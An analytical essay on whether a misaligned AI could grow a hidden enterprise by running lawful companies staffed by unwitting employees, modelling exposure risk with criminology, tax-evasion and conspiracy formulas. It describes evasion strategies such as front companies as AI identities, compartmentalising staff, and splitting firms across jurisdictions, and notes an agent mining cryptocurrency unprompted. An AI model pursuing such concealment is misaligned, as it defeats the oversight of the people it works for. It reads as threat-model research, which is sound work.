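# Unwitting employees in ordinary firms and the limits on criminal scale for a misaligned AI

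## Why criminal enterprises stay small

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Because it has no body, it would need people for any part of its plan that involved signing a lease in person, moving goods or repairing machines, at least until robots could do these things. People who know they are helping a crime can go to the police, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will. Human criminals have always had this problem. Research by economists and criminologists on how it affects the size of criminal enterprises suggests a criminal scale ceiling, a size beyond which the added risk of exposure outweighs the benefit of adding people. An AI might escape that ceiling by working through ordinary businesses whose employees believe their work is lawful. Whether it could depends first on why the ceiling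 exists and how strictly it limits size.

### Reuter's account of the illegal firm

The standard explanation comes from the economist Peter Reuter's essay *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), published by the National Institute of Justice. He and Jonathan Rubinstein had studied bookmaking, loansharking and the "numbers" (an illegal lottery) in New York in the mid-1970s. They found many small, often short-lived businesses that mostly competed with one another, although official reports since the early 1950s had described such markets as the property of a single syndicate. One group tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking but failed because it could not identify all the bookmakers it would have had to coerce. Reuter wrote the 1985 essay to work out whether this pattern was peculiar to New York or whether illegality itself keeps firms small.

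Reuter starts from three facts about any business whose product is illegal. Courts will not enforce its contracts, the police may seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone who takes part risks arrest and prison. He adds that detectives rank the people in a trade by importance and that, as everyone in the trade knows, a minor figure can generally stay free by informing on a bigger one. He calls the possibility of such deals "the critical mediating factor", because it lets people exchange what they know about the business for leniency. The entrepreneur therefore has to limit what others know, which restricts how many people he deals with and how he deals with them.

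Employees are the main threat to a criminal entrepreneur because they know the most about his business. They can tell the police what he did last month and what he will do next week, when officers could catch him with the goods. A clerk can also get leniency by informing on the entrepreneur, who gets nothing by informing on a clerk.

One response is to split up the work so that few employees meet the boss and fewer still know about future dealings. A heroin wholesaler tries to keep the people who dilute the drug from learning his name. Even in bookmaking, where the penalties were light, men who had worked together for years might not know each other's names. But the business then loses the savings from having many people in one place under one manager, and scattered staff need more supervision. The entrepreneur can also pay above the market wage and insist that the employee work for nobody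 else, which gives the employee something to lose if the boss goes to prison. This raises the cost of producing everything the business sells. In 1970s New York the premium seems to have been modest. A numbers clerk might earn $200 a week when a bank teller earned about $175, although the clerk probably paid no tax on it.

Intimidation is also expensive, though less obviously. The boss has to hire toughs to build a reputation for violence, and he has to punish on suspicion because he can never have proof. An innocent employee therefore risks a beating for someone else's disloyalty and wants extra pay for that risk. Hiring relatives is cheaper, as is drawing a few trusted people into something like a family, but neither works for a large workforce. The boss has a limited number of relatives, and Reuter remarks that an employer who tried to treat a large workforce as kin would strain credibility.

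The essay comes closest to explaining the ceiling when it discusses what employees fear from each other. Each additional colleague of the same or a lower rank is another person who might inform on an employee, and the employee, unlike the boss, cannot control how many there are. The boss may therefore have to pay each person more as more people work together, which would make the wage bill grow faster than the workforce. In a lawful firm, a new hire does not raise the wages that the existing employees must be paid.

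Illegal firms also struggle to borrow, which Reuter thought was possibly the most significant limit on their growth. A lawful firm can borrow from strangers because an outside accountant has audited its books and a court will hand over the collateral if it defaults. An illegal firm keeps as few records as it can, and no reputable accountant will vouch for them. Reuter considered whether someone could specialise in auditing criminals and concluded that it would not work. Such an auditor would be an ideal informant because he would know the inside of many enterprises, and the reputation he needed to win clients would lead the police to him. Collateral fails as well, since the lender cannot sue for it and the borrower would rather not disclose where it is. The business also depends so heavily on the person who runs it that his arrest or death may wipe out the loan.

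Adverse selection, a problem familiar from insurance, eliminates most of the remaining credit for illegal firms. A careful bookmaker cannot prove that he is careful, so lenders charge him the same rate as reckless ones. When he declines to borrow, the remaining borrowers are riskier on average, so lenders raise rates again, until hardly anyone but the riskiest borrowers will take a loan. Illegal firms therefore mostly have to fund their growth from their own profits. This hardly affects a heroin importer, whose capital may double with one successful shipment, but it considerably limits a numbers bank, which has modest earnings and needs large cash reserves.

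The firm also has little time to grow. Prison or murder may end its founder's career early, and as he ages he has reason to move his profits into lawful assets that his heirs can keep. He cannot easily sell the firm, because customers are loyal to the agent they deal with and may never have heard of the firm itself. He also cannot advertise without alerting the police, or closely supervise agents in distant cities.

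Reuter claims only that an illegal firm will be smaller than the same firm would be if its product were legal. He states that his argument yields "no theoretical results about the absolute size of the illegal enterprise", and that he cannot quantify any of the separate factors. He also allows for exceptions, chiefly where a single police force has uncontested power and can sell a monopoly to a favoured operator. His analysis therefore does not rule out a criminal enterprise of 500 people, though such an enterprise would bear costs that a lawful firm of that size does not.

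### What later research found

The direction of the prediction has held up fairly well. *The paradoxes of organized crime* (Paoli, 2002) reviews studies of illegal markets from different parts of the world, most of which describe many small, short-lived businesses. The most common form is the crew, a loose group with interchangeable jobs whose members come and go with each opportunity. Paoli argues that even the Colombian cocaine "cartels" of the 1980s fit this pattern. The Medellín and Cali groups were family manufacturing firms that pooled their shipments to the United States to save on transport and spread the risk of seizure, with each owner's packages identified by a colour or mark. The Medellín coalition broke up quickly after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died. After the Cali leaders were arrested, the head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration pointed to at least ten new independent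 operations. More recently, Campana's *The market for human smuggling* describes a similar pattern in a trade that serves millions of customers, where independent local operators work together through flexible and often temporary networks.

Other tests have contradicted Reuter. *The enterprise "model" of organized crime* (1999) compared his propositions with data on numbers gambling in New York in the 1960s, and most of them failed. This is a problem for Reuter because his own fieldwork began with the same trade in the same city. The date might explain part of the failure. Reuter says the city police were the only agency enforcing gambling laws there in 1950 but shared the work with at least three others by 1970, so the police may have remained able to protect large operators into the 1960s. But he also reports that the major protection ring of that decade sold its services to any operator,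 which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

*Is small beautiful?* (Bouchard and Ouellet, 2011) is the most direct test of whether size brings arrest sooner. It covered 112 male prison inmates who had dealt drugs in the three years before their imprisonment, and used a survival model, a statistical method for relating people's circumstances to the time before an event, in this case the end of their run as dealers. The size of a dealer's organisation made no difference, and dealers with a larger core network of criminal contacts lasted longer. This appears to contradict the idea that each additional person adds danger. However, everyone in the sample had ended up in prison, so dealers who were never caught are missing, and those who chose to run bigger organisations may have had better protection to begin with. The study also measured how long a dealer lasted, not how long an enterprise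 did. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that the risk of arrest rises steeply with size.

Some criminal organisations are large. Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico*, estimated that Mexican cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members in 2022, which would make them together the country's fifth-largest employer. They calculated how many members the cartels must have, and how fast they must recruit, from rough figures for how many people die, disappear or go to prison and an assumption about what share of those people belong to cartels. The members were spread over 150 groups, most of them small and local, but the largest, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, had 17.9% of the total, or about 31,000 people, and the Sinaloa Cartel had 8.9%.

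These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The model assumes that cartel members account for 10% of the observed deaths and 5% of the imprisonments, and it starts from a size distribution in which a few groups are very large. *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law...* (2023), a reply to the study, objects that the total follows from an assumed coefficient and notes that the cartels "are not a coherent corporation". But even if the Jalisco cartel were a tenth of its estimated size, it would have about 3,000 members, far more than any of the New York bookmakers had.

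The cartel also does not seem to pay its members much to stay silent. According to AS/COA, an organisation covering Latin American affairs, logs allegedly found in the hideout of the cartel's leader showed low-ranking members earning as little as $140 a week. That is at least 50% more than the Mexican minimum wage, but little for such dangerous work. Members also do leave with information to trade. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that in 2021 the cartels lost 5,700 members to prison and 6,500 to fighting among themselves, but still grew because they recruited 19,300.

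Some criminal enterprises grow large, most likely because exposure does little harm to an organisation whose existence is no secret. An informant damages an enterprise only if someone acts on the information. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, acknowledge that some criminal enterprises employ thousands, and they trace the large ones to weak states or to long-standing accommodations with politicians and police. By contrast, they attribute the Netherlands' modest organised crime problem to a well-run state, even though the country is the main entry point for cocaine and heroin into Europe. Sustained enforcement has also shrunk the American and Sicilian mafias, the Japanese yakuza and the Chinese triads. The yakuza were once tolerated so openly that, Paoli reports, most groups were officially registered and listed in the telephone book before a 1991 law.

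Unlike Reuter's firms, the mafias Paoli describes are brotherhoods that predate the modern drug trade. They have initiation rites, lifelong obligations of mutual aid, and political functions such as taxing businesses in their territory. Ritual kinship extends the loyalty of relatives to unrelated members, which eases the shortage that Reuter identified. But the unit that does business stays fairly small. The Calabrian 'Ndrangheta consists of about ninety families, each free to plan its own ventures, and individual members also have wide freedom. A mafia's total membership therefore overstates how many people share the secrets of any one crime.

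Illegal markets that adjoin legal ones are another exception. Paoli notes that large enterprises do operate in these markets, which include arms smuggling, cigarette smuggling and money laundering. The participants are lawful companies, or their employees, with an illegal sideline that usually brings in a small part of their revenue. Reuter and Tonry mention major tobacco companies that worked with mafias to smuggle their own products, and international banks that paid billions of dollars in fines for moving criminal money. These companies grew large through lawful trade, with audited accounts, bank loans and enforceable contracts.

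### Putting the ceiling in a formula

For an enterprise that does depend on secrecy, a simple calculation shows how quickly numbers become dangerous. Suppose that n people know about a plan, that each of them has the same probability p of exposing it in a given year, and that they act independently. If one exposure is enough to end the plan, the probability that it survives the year is

(1 − p)^n

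Suppose each person who knows about a plan has an independent 2% chance of exposing it each year. The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. A plan that 5 people know about then has a 90% chance of surviving the year, compared with 36% for 50 people and under 2% for 200. Over five years, the chance falls to 60% for 5 people and less than 1% for 50.

If each person adds the same amount to the plan's earnings, and exposure wipes out the year's earnings, the formula also determines the ceiling. The expected gain is then proportional to n(1 − p)^n, which rises until n is about 1/p and then falls. When p is 2%, the fiftieth person adds nothing to the expected gain and the fifty-first reduces it. Halving p doubles the best size. Reuter's entrepreneur lowers p when he splits up the work or pays for loyalty.

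Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to model whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He estimated p from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year, for PRISM, to 245 in a million, for the FBI. These are far below 2%, and at such rates even a group of 200 looks safe.

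| Yearly chance that one person exposes the plan | 5 people survive the year | 50 people | 200 people | Size at which one more person stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (illustration) | 90% | 36% | under 2% | about 50 |
| 0.5% (illustration) | 98% | 78% | 37% | about 200 |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, FBI case) | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | about 4,100 |

Grimes meant his numbers as lower bounds, however, and he got them by counting whole staffs as if everyone knew. For PRISM he used all 30,000 of the agency's employees. For the FBI he used 500 forensic staff, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the same calculation puts p at about 0.4% a year, eighteen times his figure. The people in these cases were also salaried state employees whom nobody was arresting, so they lacked the incentive of Reuter's informants, who talk because a detective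 has offered them their freedom. For a criminal enterprise under active investigation, p is probably higher still, though how much higher is a guess.

Grimes also uses the quantity a little differently, as a yearly rate of exposure, so his model gives very large groups a better chance of lasting. With 200 people and a p of 2%, it gives a 37% chance of lasting the year, while the simpler formula gives under 2%. The two nearly agree for small groups with a low p.

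The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, but their decisions tend to cluster, because one arrest leads to others and one disaffected relative may take a cousin along. For a given p, clustering makes a year without exposure more likely. Splitting up the work has a similar effect, since a person who knows only a fragment can expose only a fragment. But p probably rises as an enterprise grows, because the police are keener to catch a bigger enterprise and so offer more leniency for informing on it. With p at 2%, the formula would give the Jalisco cartel's 31,000 knowing members effectively no chance of going a year without exposure. The cartel's survival shows that in parts of Mexico one exposure is nowhere near enough to end an organisation. The risk to an enterprise therefore depends on the chance that somebody talks and that the authorities then act effectively.

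### Degrees of knowledge

The count so far includes only people who know they are helping a criminal plan. But knowledge comes in degrees, which matter both legally and for the count. A knowing accomplice helps a plan they know is unlawful. An unwitting employee does paid work that serves a hidden plan but believes the work is lawful. Between them is the person who suspects wrongdoing and chooses not to find out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the law often treats it as knowledge.

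*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI agents that hire people ("taskers") for errands ("tasks"). AI agents already post jobs for people on a platform called RentAHuman, where one listing from February 2026 asked for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into pieces that are each lawful, so that nobody who does one piece could tell what the whole is for.

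Criminal law has long used the term "innocent agent" for someone who is used in this way to carry out another person's crime unknowingly. Krook illustrates the doctrine with the English case of *Saunders & Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife, because she knew nothing of the poison. Under the doctrine, the guilty person is whoever planned the act and knew what it was.

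Ignorance protects a worker only if it is genuine. Krook warns that a tasker who suspects a crime and takes a "don't ask questions" approach may have the guilty mind that the offence requires. This also matters for the size of an enterprise, because a wilfully blind employee can be charged and so has a reason to bargain after an arrest, even if he can offer only a suspicion and a few names. He therefore counts towards n in the formula, perhaps with a lower p than a full accomplice.

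When the planner is an AI, the guilt that moves up the chain attaches to no one. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and arrange the meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind in law. The hired workers are liable only if they knew. Krook calls this a responsibility gap and proposes new offences to close it, including strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and taskers where the risks are commonly known.

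An AI's plan could come to light even if there were nobody at the top to put on trial. A knowing accomplice could still go to the police, and investigators would still want to hear about the plan. An unwitting employee has no crime to confess and no leniency to seek, so one can argue that an ordinary firm escapes the costs Reuter described. However, employees who know of no crime may still notice something odd and report it.

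## The argument that unwitting employees remove the limit

Suppose a misaligned AI controls a registered company with 1,000 employees who all believe their work is lawful. In the formula (1 − p)^n, n counts the people who know about the plan. Nobody at this company does, so n is zero and the result is 1 for any value of p, however many more unwitting employees it hires. If such a company is possible, the criminal scale ceiling does not apply to it.

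No single text seems to make this argument from beginning to end. Its parts come from Reuter's economics of illegal firms, a law professor's article about companies run by algorithms, Krook's paper on AI agents that hire people, and a scenario that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. Criminal enterprises stay small because it is expensive to restrict who knows about the crime.
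2. Employees who believe their work is lawful have no guilty knowledge, so they have nothing to confess and nothing to trade for leniency.
3. An ordinary firm can advertise jobs, sue on its contracts, borrow money and grow.
4. An AI can hold the whole plan itself, so no human being needs to know it.

The conclusion is that a misaligned AI working through an ordinary firm could employ as many people as any other business in the same trade.

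The first premise simplifies Reuter. His essay for the National Institute of Justice gives the need to restrict knowledge as one of three main reasons why illegal firms stay small. The other two reasons, which the third premise deals with, are that these firms lack outside credit and that courts will not enforce their contracts. The second premise combines his account of informing with the innocent agent doctrine, under which a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is not guilty of it.

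Only the fourth premise is specifically about AI. Human criminals can also set up a front company, a registered business that hides its real purpose, and hire people who don't know what that purpose is. But one person can plan and supervise only so much, and may have to confide in others as the business grows. Suppose a company has ten senior managers, a hundred junior managers and a thousand workers. If the senior managers have to know the plan, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in a year, the plan has an 82% chance of staying secret for the year. If the junior managers also have to know, with the same risk each, the chance falls to 11%. An AI that did all the planning and coordination itself could keep every employee ignorant. A clever human boss might come close to this, so the AI's advantage depends on how much of a firm it can run alone.

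### The costs a lawful firm escapes

The clearest savings are on labour. Reuter's illegal employers paid extra for silence, but a firm with unwitting employees can pay the ordinary wage. It doesn't need anyone to intimidate them, and it can hire the best person for the job instead of a relative. A new colleague doesn't make the existing staff more nervous, since they have nothing to fear from one another. They can also work in one building under one manager, provided that their tasks still look harmless when they discuss them with each other.

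The firm can also advertise. Reuter uses beer as an example. Reaching ten million potential drinkers on television costs less than ten times as much as reaching one million, so a large brewer pays less per customer. An illegal seller lacks this advantage. A lawful firm's customers also become loyal to the firm itself, and the owner can sell that goodwill.

Reuter's bookmaker had no credit and no accountant reading his books. A lawful firm can borrow from strangers and sue a supplier who fails to deliver, but both expose it to scrutiny. Auditors and lenders have to examine the firm before they trust it, and a firm that sues has to produce documents and witnesses.

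The risk of seizure and arrest is smaller but does not disappear. Police have no reason to seize the stock of a business that sells something lawful, and its employees do not risk prison. But if investigators learn the firm's real purpose, it may lose more than a bookmaker would, because its assets are in registered accounts and at known addresses.

Two further obstacles to growth depend on who is in charge. The founder's short career would still be a problem for a human criminal with a respectable front company, but an AI does not age and has no heirs to provide for. The other obstacle is supervision, which every large firm has to pay for. Reuter suggests that the difficulty of monitoring each person's work in a large group may limit the size of lawful firms in some industries. An AI that could read every message and check every invoice might supervise more cheaply than human managers do,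 or it might manage people badly and reach its limit sooner. Either way, the limit would come from management and have little to do with secrecy.

One disadvantage of a lawful firm is that it must compete on ordinary terms, which an illegal firm may not have to do. On Reuter's figures, the price of heroin may rise as much as a hundredfold between production and final sale. A firm that cleans offices or ships parcels earns nothing close to that markup. This would matter to an AI that wanted money quickly, but less to one that mainly wanted the use of people and premises, since its firm would only have to cover its costs.

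### A company as a disguise for an AI

A company would also give an AI an identity. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argues that this identity would hide what controls the company, and that companies controlled by algorithms would prosper first in crime and other antisocial activities.

The article builds on a proposal by another law professor, Shawn Bayern. Software is property in law, so it cannot own anything, sign a contract or sue, but a company can do all three. In 2014 Bayern pointed out that somebody could put software in control of a limited liability company, a common American business form, and the software could then in effect use the company's rights. His example was a vending machine business whose software pays people to install and restock the machines. LoPucki calls such a company an algorithmic entity if the software makes the company's decisions without human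 participation and the software's creator can no longer change it.

LoPucki illustrates what a company adds with the example of an algorithm that locks up people's data and demands a ransom. The algorithm could collect the ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it could not then rent a building, open a bank account or deal with lawful suppliers, because these require an identity. Posing as a human would involve fraud and would always risk discovery, and business partners would expect to meet the same person over time. A company would give the algorithm a lawful identity. Different people could represent the company at different times without looking odd, since staff change in every business. Hired agents and employees could open its bank accounts, conduct interviews, meet customers and go to court for it.

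LoPucki's prediction about crime is a claim about comparative advantage. An algorithm that rents out bicycles runs much the same risks as its human competitors. In crime, human owners may go to prison or die, while an algorithm has no body and faces neither risk. Its advantage over human rivals is therefore largest in crime. This is a reason to expect algorithms to do well there, but it does not quite establish that they would prosper there first, because that would also depend on how much money each trade offered and how hard it was to run.

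The danger also rests, according to LoPucki, on four features of company law:

- An algorithm can lawfully have sole control of an American limited liability company, and of most other kinds of company in most countries.
- A company can move from one legal system to another quickly and easily.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
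- Governments compete to sell registrations, and companies can easily move, so a government that tried to regulate algorithmic control would mostly drive companies elsewhere. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from this business in 2005.

Lawyers disagree about the first feature. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of two of the relevant statutes and cites Matthew Scherer's argument that they allow a company without members to exist only briefly. But LoPucki thinks other arrangements would satisfy the law, and tested this in Delaware by filing a corporate charter that replaced the board of directors with another company. The state accepted the filing, though acceptance is weaker evidence than a court ruling, especially from a registry that, by LoPucki's own account, asks few questions. The dispute may not matter much for a misaligned AI, which could also work through a company whose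 human directors had left the decisions to it. The third feature is the most likely to be out of date, because the rules on disclosing ownership have changed since 2018.

Bayern saw few drawbacks in such companies. He argued that an algorithm could already do almost as much "with a single willing collaborator" who is a legal person. LoPucki gives three replies. First, almost any human collaborator would refuse to do some things an algorithm would do. Second, the state can threaten a human collaborator with prison, and friends and relatives can put pressure on him. Third, an algorithm can quickly copy itself into new companies, while each copy of a human-controlled company needs either another suitable human or the same one again, and using the same person gives courts a reason to treat the companies as one.

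The reply about copying matters most for the criminal scale ceiling. A single knowing accomplice with a 2% chance of exposing the plan each year adds little risk, so Bayern's point is strong for a single company. But if an AI ran fifty companies, each headed by a different knowing accomplice, the chance that none of them exposed the plan in a year would be 36%. Without accomplices, adding companies would not increase this risk.

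The company in LoPucki's account hides that an algorithm controls it, but its employees are unwitting only if it also hides the purpose of their work. People might know that their manager is an AI and still believe that the business is honest, or know that they are committing a crime but not that an AI is behind it. One of the article's examples is a company that matches hired killers with customers. The killers would be knowing accomplices, so that company would face much the same problem as Reuter's entrepreneur.

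### Workers who do not know the plan

Yudkowsky described a deceived human helper ten years before LoPucki's article, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was answering the objection that an AI that thinks very fast would pose little threat because it could change the world only at the speed of human hands. In his scenario, the AI finds at least one person with an internet connection and pays them, threatens them or deceives them with a made-up background story, so that they do a short physical job. The job lets the AI start building its own tools, and it then no longer depends on human hands. He restated the scenario in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI bribes or persuades someone who "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad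 abilities).

This is the earliest of the texts to suggest that a person could help carry out an AI's plan without understanding it. But the limit on criminal scale does not affect this scenario, because the AI needs so little human help. Even a helper who knew everything would add almost no risk, since a 2% chance of exposure in a year is about 0.04% in a week. The scenario also assumes an AI with scientific abilities far beyond any human's. An AI that could not make its own tools so quickly would need more people for longer, and only then would it matter whether a thousand employees could remain unaware for years.

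Krook considers AI agents much closer to today's. He compares them to the mastermind in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan, while the others learn only what they need for their own part. He develops three scenarios.

The first is the pyramid scheme described earlier. Krook also cites a real case in which an Alibaba agent began mining cryptocurrency during training, although its task neither asked for this nor required it. The agent hired nobody, so the case supports the idea that an AI may break rules unprompted, but not the idea that it can organise people to help.

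In the second scenario, a user wants to commit a crime and bypasses the agent's safeguards to get its help. Krook's introduction describes this user as anonymous, with unknown intentions. In the third, a user gives a criminal instruction to a team of agents, which then hire people themselves. Krook sees this as a version of the "many hands" problem in business ethics, where a company does harm but so many people contributed that no individual is clearly to blame.

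Krook takes the term "responsibility gap" from Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004 for machines that act in ways their makers cannot foresee. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that nobody will be responsible for what it does. The gap is widest in the first scenario, where perhaps no human intended a crime. In the second, the user is guilty in the ordinary way, and the courts may be able to use the chat logs as evidence. There is a gap in that scenario only if the agent also commits an unrelated crime that the user neither intended nor foresaw.

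These differences probably affect how much an informant can gain. Detectives bargain with minor figures to reach more important ones, and if a misaligned AI is acting alone, there may be no more important person to convict. Even a knowing accomplice would then have less to offer, although the police would still want help stopping the plan and finding the money. An accomplice who can identify a criminal user has much more to offer. The argument that the limit disappears is therefore stronger for an AI that pursues its own goals than for a human criminal who uses AI as a tool.

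Krook's first scenario also helps explain how the company comes to exist, which is a difficulty in LoPucki's account. LoPucki supposes that somebody launches it deliberately, for reasons ranging from terrorism to philanthropy to curiosity. In Krook's scenario, nobody has to intend to create the company, because the agent hires people to establish it. The agent still needs a user to provide payment details or a login before it can hire anyone.

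There is little evidence that agents can hire people on a large scale. The jobs on RentAHuman, the platform where agents post errands, include taking a photograph, tasting a food product and attending a meeting. Krook treats the site as a prototype and reports that some users call it a scam. It is also easier to hide the purpose of an errand than the purpose of a long-term job. Someone who takes one photograph for a stranger has little chance of working out what it is for, but an employee who stays for three years gets to know the customers, the suppliers and the other staff.

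### What the argument has to assume

n stays at zero only if the employees remain unaware for as long as the plan lasts. Lacking proof is not enough, because a wilfully blind employee still counts towards n. Even an employee who suspects nothing criminal may report something that an investigator can combine with other facts. We can judge how likely this is from what people inside dishonest firms have noticed in the past and what they did about it.

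The AI must also be able to hire and supervise these people and keep the business solvent without a human deputy who gradually comes to understand what the firm is for. LoPucki wrote that most commentators thought software as sophisticated as the programs that had beaten people at chess, *Jeopardy!* and Go could run a profitable business. Winning a game is poor evidence of that ability, and records of AI systems running businesses are a much better test.

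Outsiders such as banks and auditors also have to miss the purpose. A bank may ask who the beneficial owner is, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, and an auditor may ask what a payment was for. The firm could deal less with banks and auditors, but it would lose much of the credit that the third premise depends on.

Finally, the harmful tasks themselves have to pass as lawful work. For any that cannot, the AI needs a machine or a knowing accomplice. With p at 2%, a plan with five accomplices among a thousand unwitting employees would have a 90% chance of surviving the year. With fifty accomplices, the chance would fall to 36%, the same as for an enterprise of fifty criminals alone. How much the unwitting workforce helps therefore depends on how many of the tasks are plainly criminal. Outside checks are a stricter limit, because a single bank or auditor that recognised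 the purpose and reported it could end the plan even if no employee knew anything.

The limit disappears completely only if all four assumptions hold. Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 chapter that each detail added to a story makes it less probable, yet people tend to judge the more detailed story more likely. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, all four would be true with a probability of 24%. They are probably not independent, since an AI skilled enough to manage a large firm might also be better at keeping its staff and its bank from suspecting anything.

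## The argument that a limit remains

In the case for an unlimited workforce, n is zero because none of the firm's employees knows the plan. There are three replies, and each could be right even if the other two are wrong. First, people who know nothing of a plan may still expose it. Second, the records that a lawful firm needs in order to grow also open it to inspection. Third, a firm that does only lawful work is not a criminal enterprise, so its size doesn't show how large a criminal enterprise can grow.

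### Employees who know nothing can still expose a plan

The formula (1 − p)^n counts only people who know. Suppose instead that k people know about the plan, each with a yearly probability p of exposing it, and that m unwitting employees each expose it with a yearly probability q. If they all act independently, the probability that the plan survives the year is

(1 − p)^k × (1 − q)^m

An unwitting employee cannot reveal the plan itself, so q is the chance that he notices something odd and tells somebody outside the firm, who then follows it up far enough to stop the plan.

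Suppose p is 2% and q is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Then about 2,000 unwitting employees carry the same risk as 50 knowing accomplices. Both values are illustrative, and evidence on how often staff report wrongdoing has to come from real firms.

| Knowing accomplices (p = 2%) | Unwitting employees (q = 0.05%) | Plan survives one year | Plan survives five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 36% | 0.6% |
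| 0 | 2,000 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 61% | 8% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 55% | 5% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.7% | effectively nil |

The best size is about 1/q for unwitting employees, on the same assumptions that make it about 1/p for accomplices. The ceiling therefore rises from about 50 people to about 2,000 but does not disappear.

Economists have used nearly the same formula to explain why large firms mostly pay their taxes. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) tried to explain why evasion in rich countries is much less common than the standard theory predicts, given that audits are rare and fines are low. In their model, a firm and its N employees agree to under-report wages, and each employee has a probability ε of revealing the true figures, whether by mistake or because of a grievance or moral objection. They keep the unpaid tax if nobody talks, and otherwise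 pay it plus a fine of θ times the tax. Cheating therefore stops being profitable once the probability that nobody talks, (1 − ε)^N, falls to θ/(1 + θ). With a fine equal to the tax, that threshold is one half, which a firm reaches at 69 employees if ε is 1% and at about 1,400 if ε is 0.05%.

Randomised tax audits in Denmark fit this prediction. Kleven and colleagues report a detected evasion rate of 4.7% for firms with no employees, and much lower rates for firms with many. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, so the pattern does not prove that employees are the reason. The employees in the main model know about the cheating, which makes them accomplices. But an employee can make a mistake or hold a grievance without knowing about a crime. In Japan, laid-off workers can claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions. Their claims help the government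 find employers who evaded the contributions, so a worker may expose the evasion without having suspected it.

An employee who does become suspicious has less to lose by talking than an accomplice does. The philosopher Charles Pigden, whom *Suspicious conspiracy theories* quotes, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members lose little and gain much by defecting. An innocent employee who defects risks only his job and may receive a reward. The US tax authority pays whistleblowers 15–30% of the revenue it recovers in cases involving more than $2 million.

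In some kinds of work, uninformed colleagues may be a bigger danger to a secret scheme than informed ones. Grimes thought a few dishonest scientists could not fake the evidence for climate change without the rest of their field knowing, because the others would examine the data and find the fraud. This reasoning probably applies to firms where employees check each other's work, but less well to a warehouse where nobody has a reason to ask what is in the boxes.

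### What happens when colleagues talk

The extended formula assumes that employees act independently, which is unrealistic for coworkers who talk to each other. Grimes acknowledges that his model leaves out interactions between members and suggests simulating members individually. His later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), also treats exposure as "memoryless", so that a person is as likely to reveal a secret in the fifth year as in the first. This is doubtful for unwitting employees too, because someone who has seen odd invoices for five years may become more likely to ask about them, or may stop noticing them.

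An example shows how much conversation can matter. Suppose 2,000 employees work in 100 offices of 20 people. Each has a 5% chance of noticing something odd during the year, and anyone who notices has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, so q is again 0.05%. Only the effect that colleagues have on each other varies in the table. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Effect of colleagues | Plan survives one year |
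|---|---|
| None, because everyone decides alone | 37% |
| Everyone in an office notices the same things and makes the same decision | 95% |
| Colleagues talk nine out of ten potential informants out of it | 90% |
| If two or more people in an office notice something, each has a 10% chance of exposing the plan | 0.2% |

Conversation among employees can therefore protect the plan if they reassure each other, or ruin it if two facts that looked harmless separately look alarming together. An AI could keep its staff apart to prevent them from connecting such facts, but it would then face the same disadvantages as Reuter's entrepreneur did when he scattered his workers.

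Suspicion can also move people from m to k, since a wilfully blind employee counts as one who knows. If 20 of the 2,000 employees became wilfully blind and each then had an accomplice's 2% chance of exposing the plan, the plan's chance of surviving the year would fall from 37% to 25%.

### How small the risk per employee could be

Everything so far depends on q, and a defender of the unlimited workforce can say that 0.05% is far too high. The rates that Grimes estimated are a rough check. He counted whole staffs, so his figures may be closer to q than to p. At the rate from the FBI forensic scandal, it would take about 4,100 unwitting employees to match the risk from 50 accomplices with a p of 2%. At the rate from the PRISM surveillance programme, it would take nearly 250,000, more people than almost any company employs. Both rates are lower bounds, so the true rates are probably higher.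 But the people who exposed those two programmes understood what they had found, and an unwitting employee would not.

Kleven and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which each employee knows only whether the firm misreports his own pay. A firm of any size can then go on cheating, provided it does so with only a limited number of people. As the firm grows, the share of wages it hides shrinks towards zero. In this version, the limit applies only to the number of people who know, so the rest of the workforce can grow freely.

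An AI could also divide its workforce between companies. If 2,000 employees worked for 20 separate companies of 100, and exposing one company did not affect the others, the AI would expect to lose about one company a year. LoPucki argues that if copies of an algorithm control companies in three jurisdictions, a court that closes one or seizes its assets does not affect the others. But investigators who close one company usually want to know whom it paid and who gave it instructions. If that leads them to the other 19, the chance that the whole plan survives the year is back to 37%.

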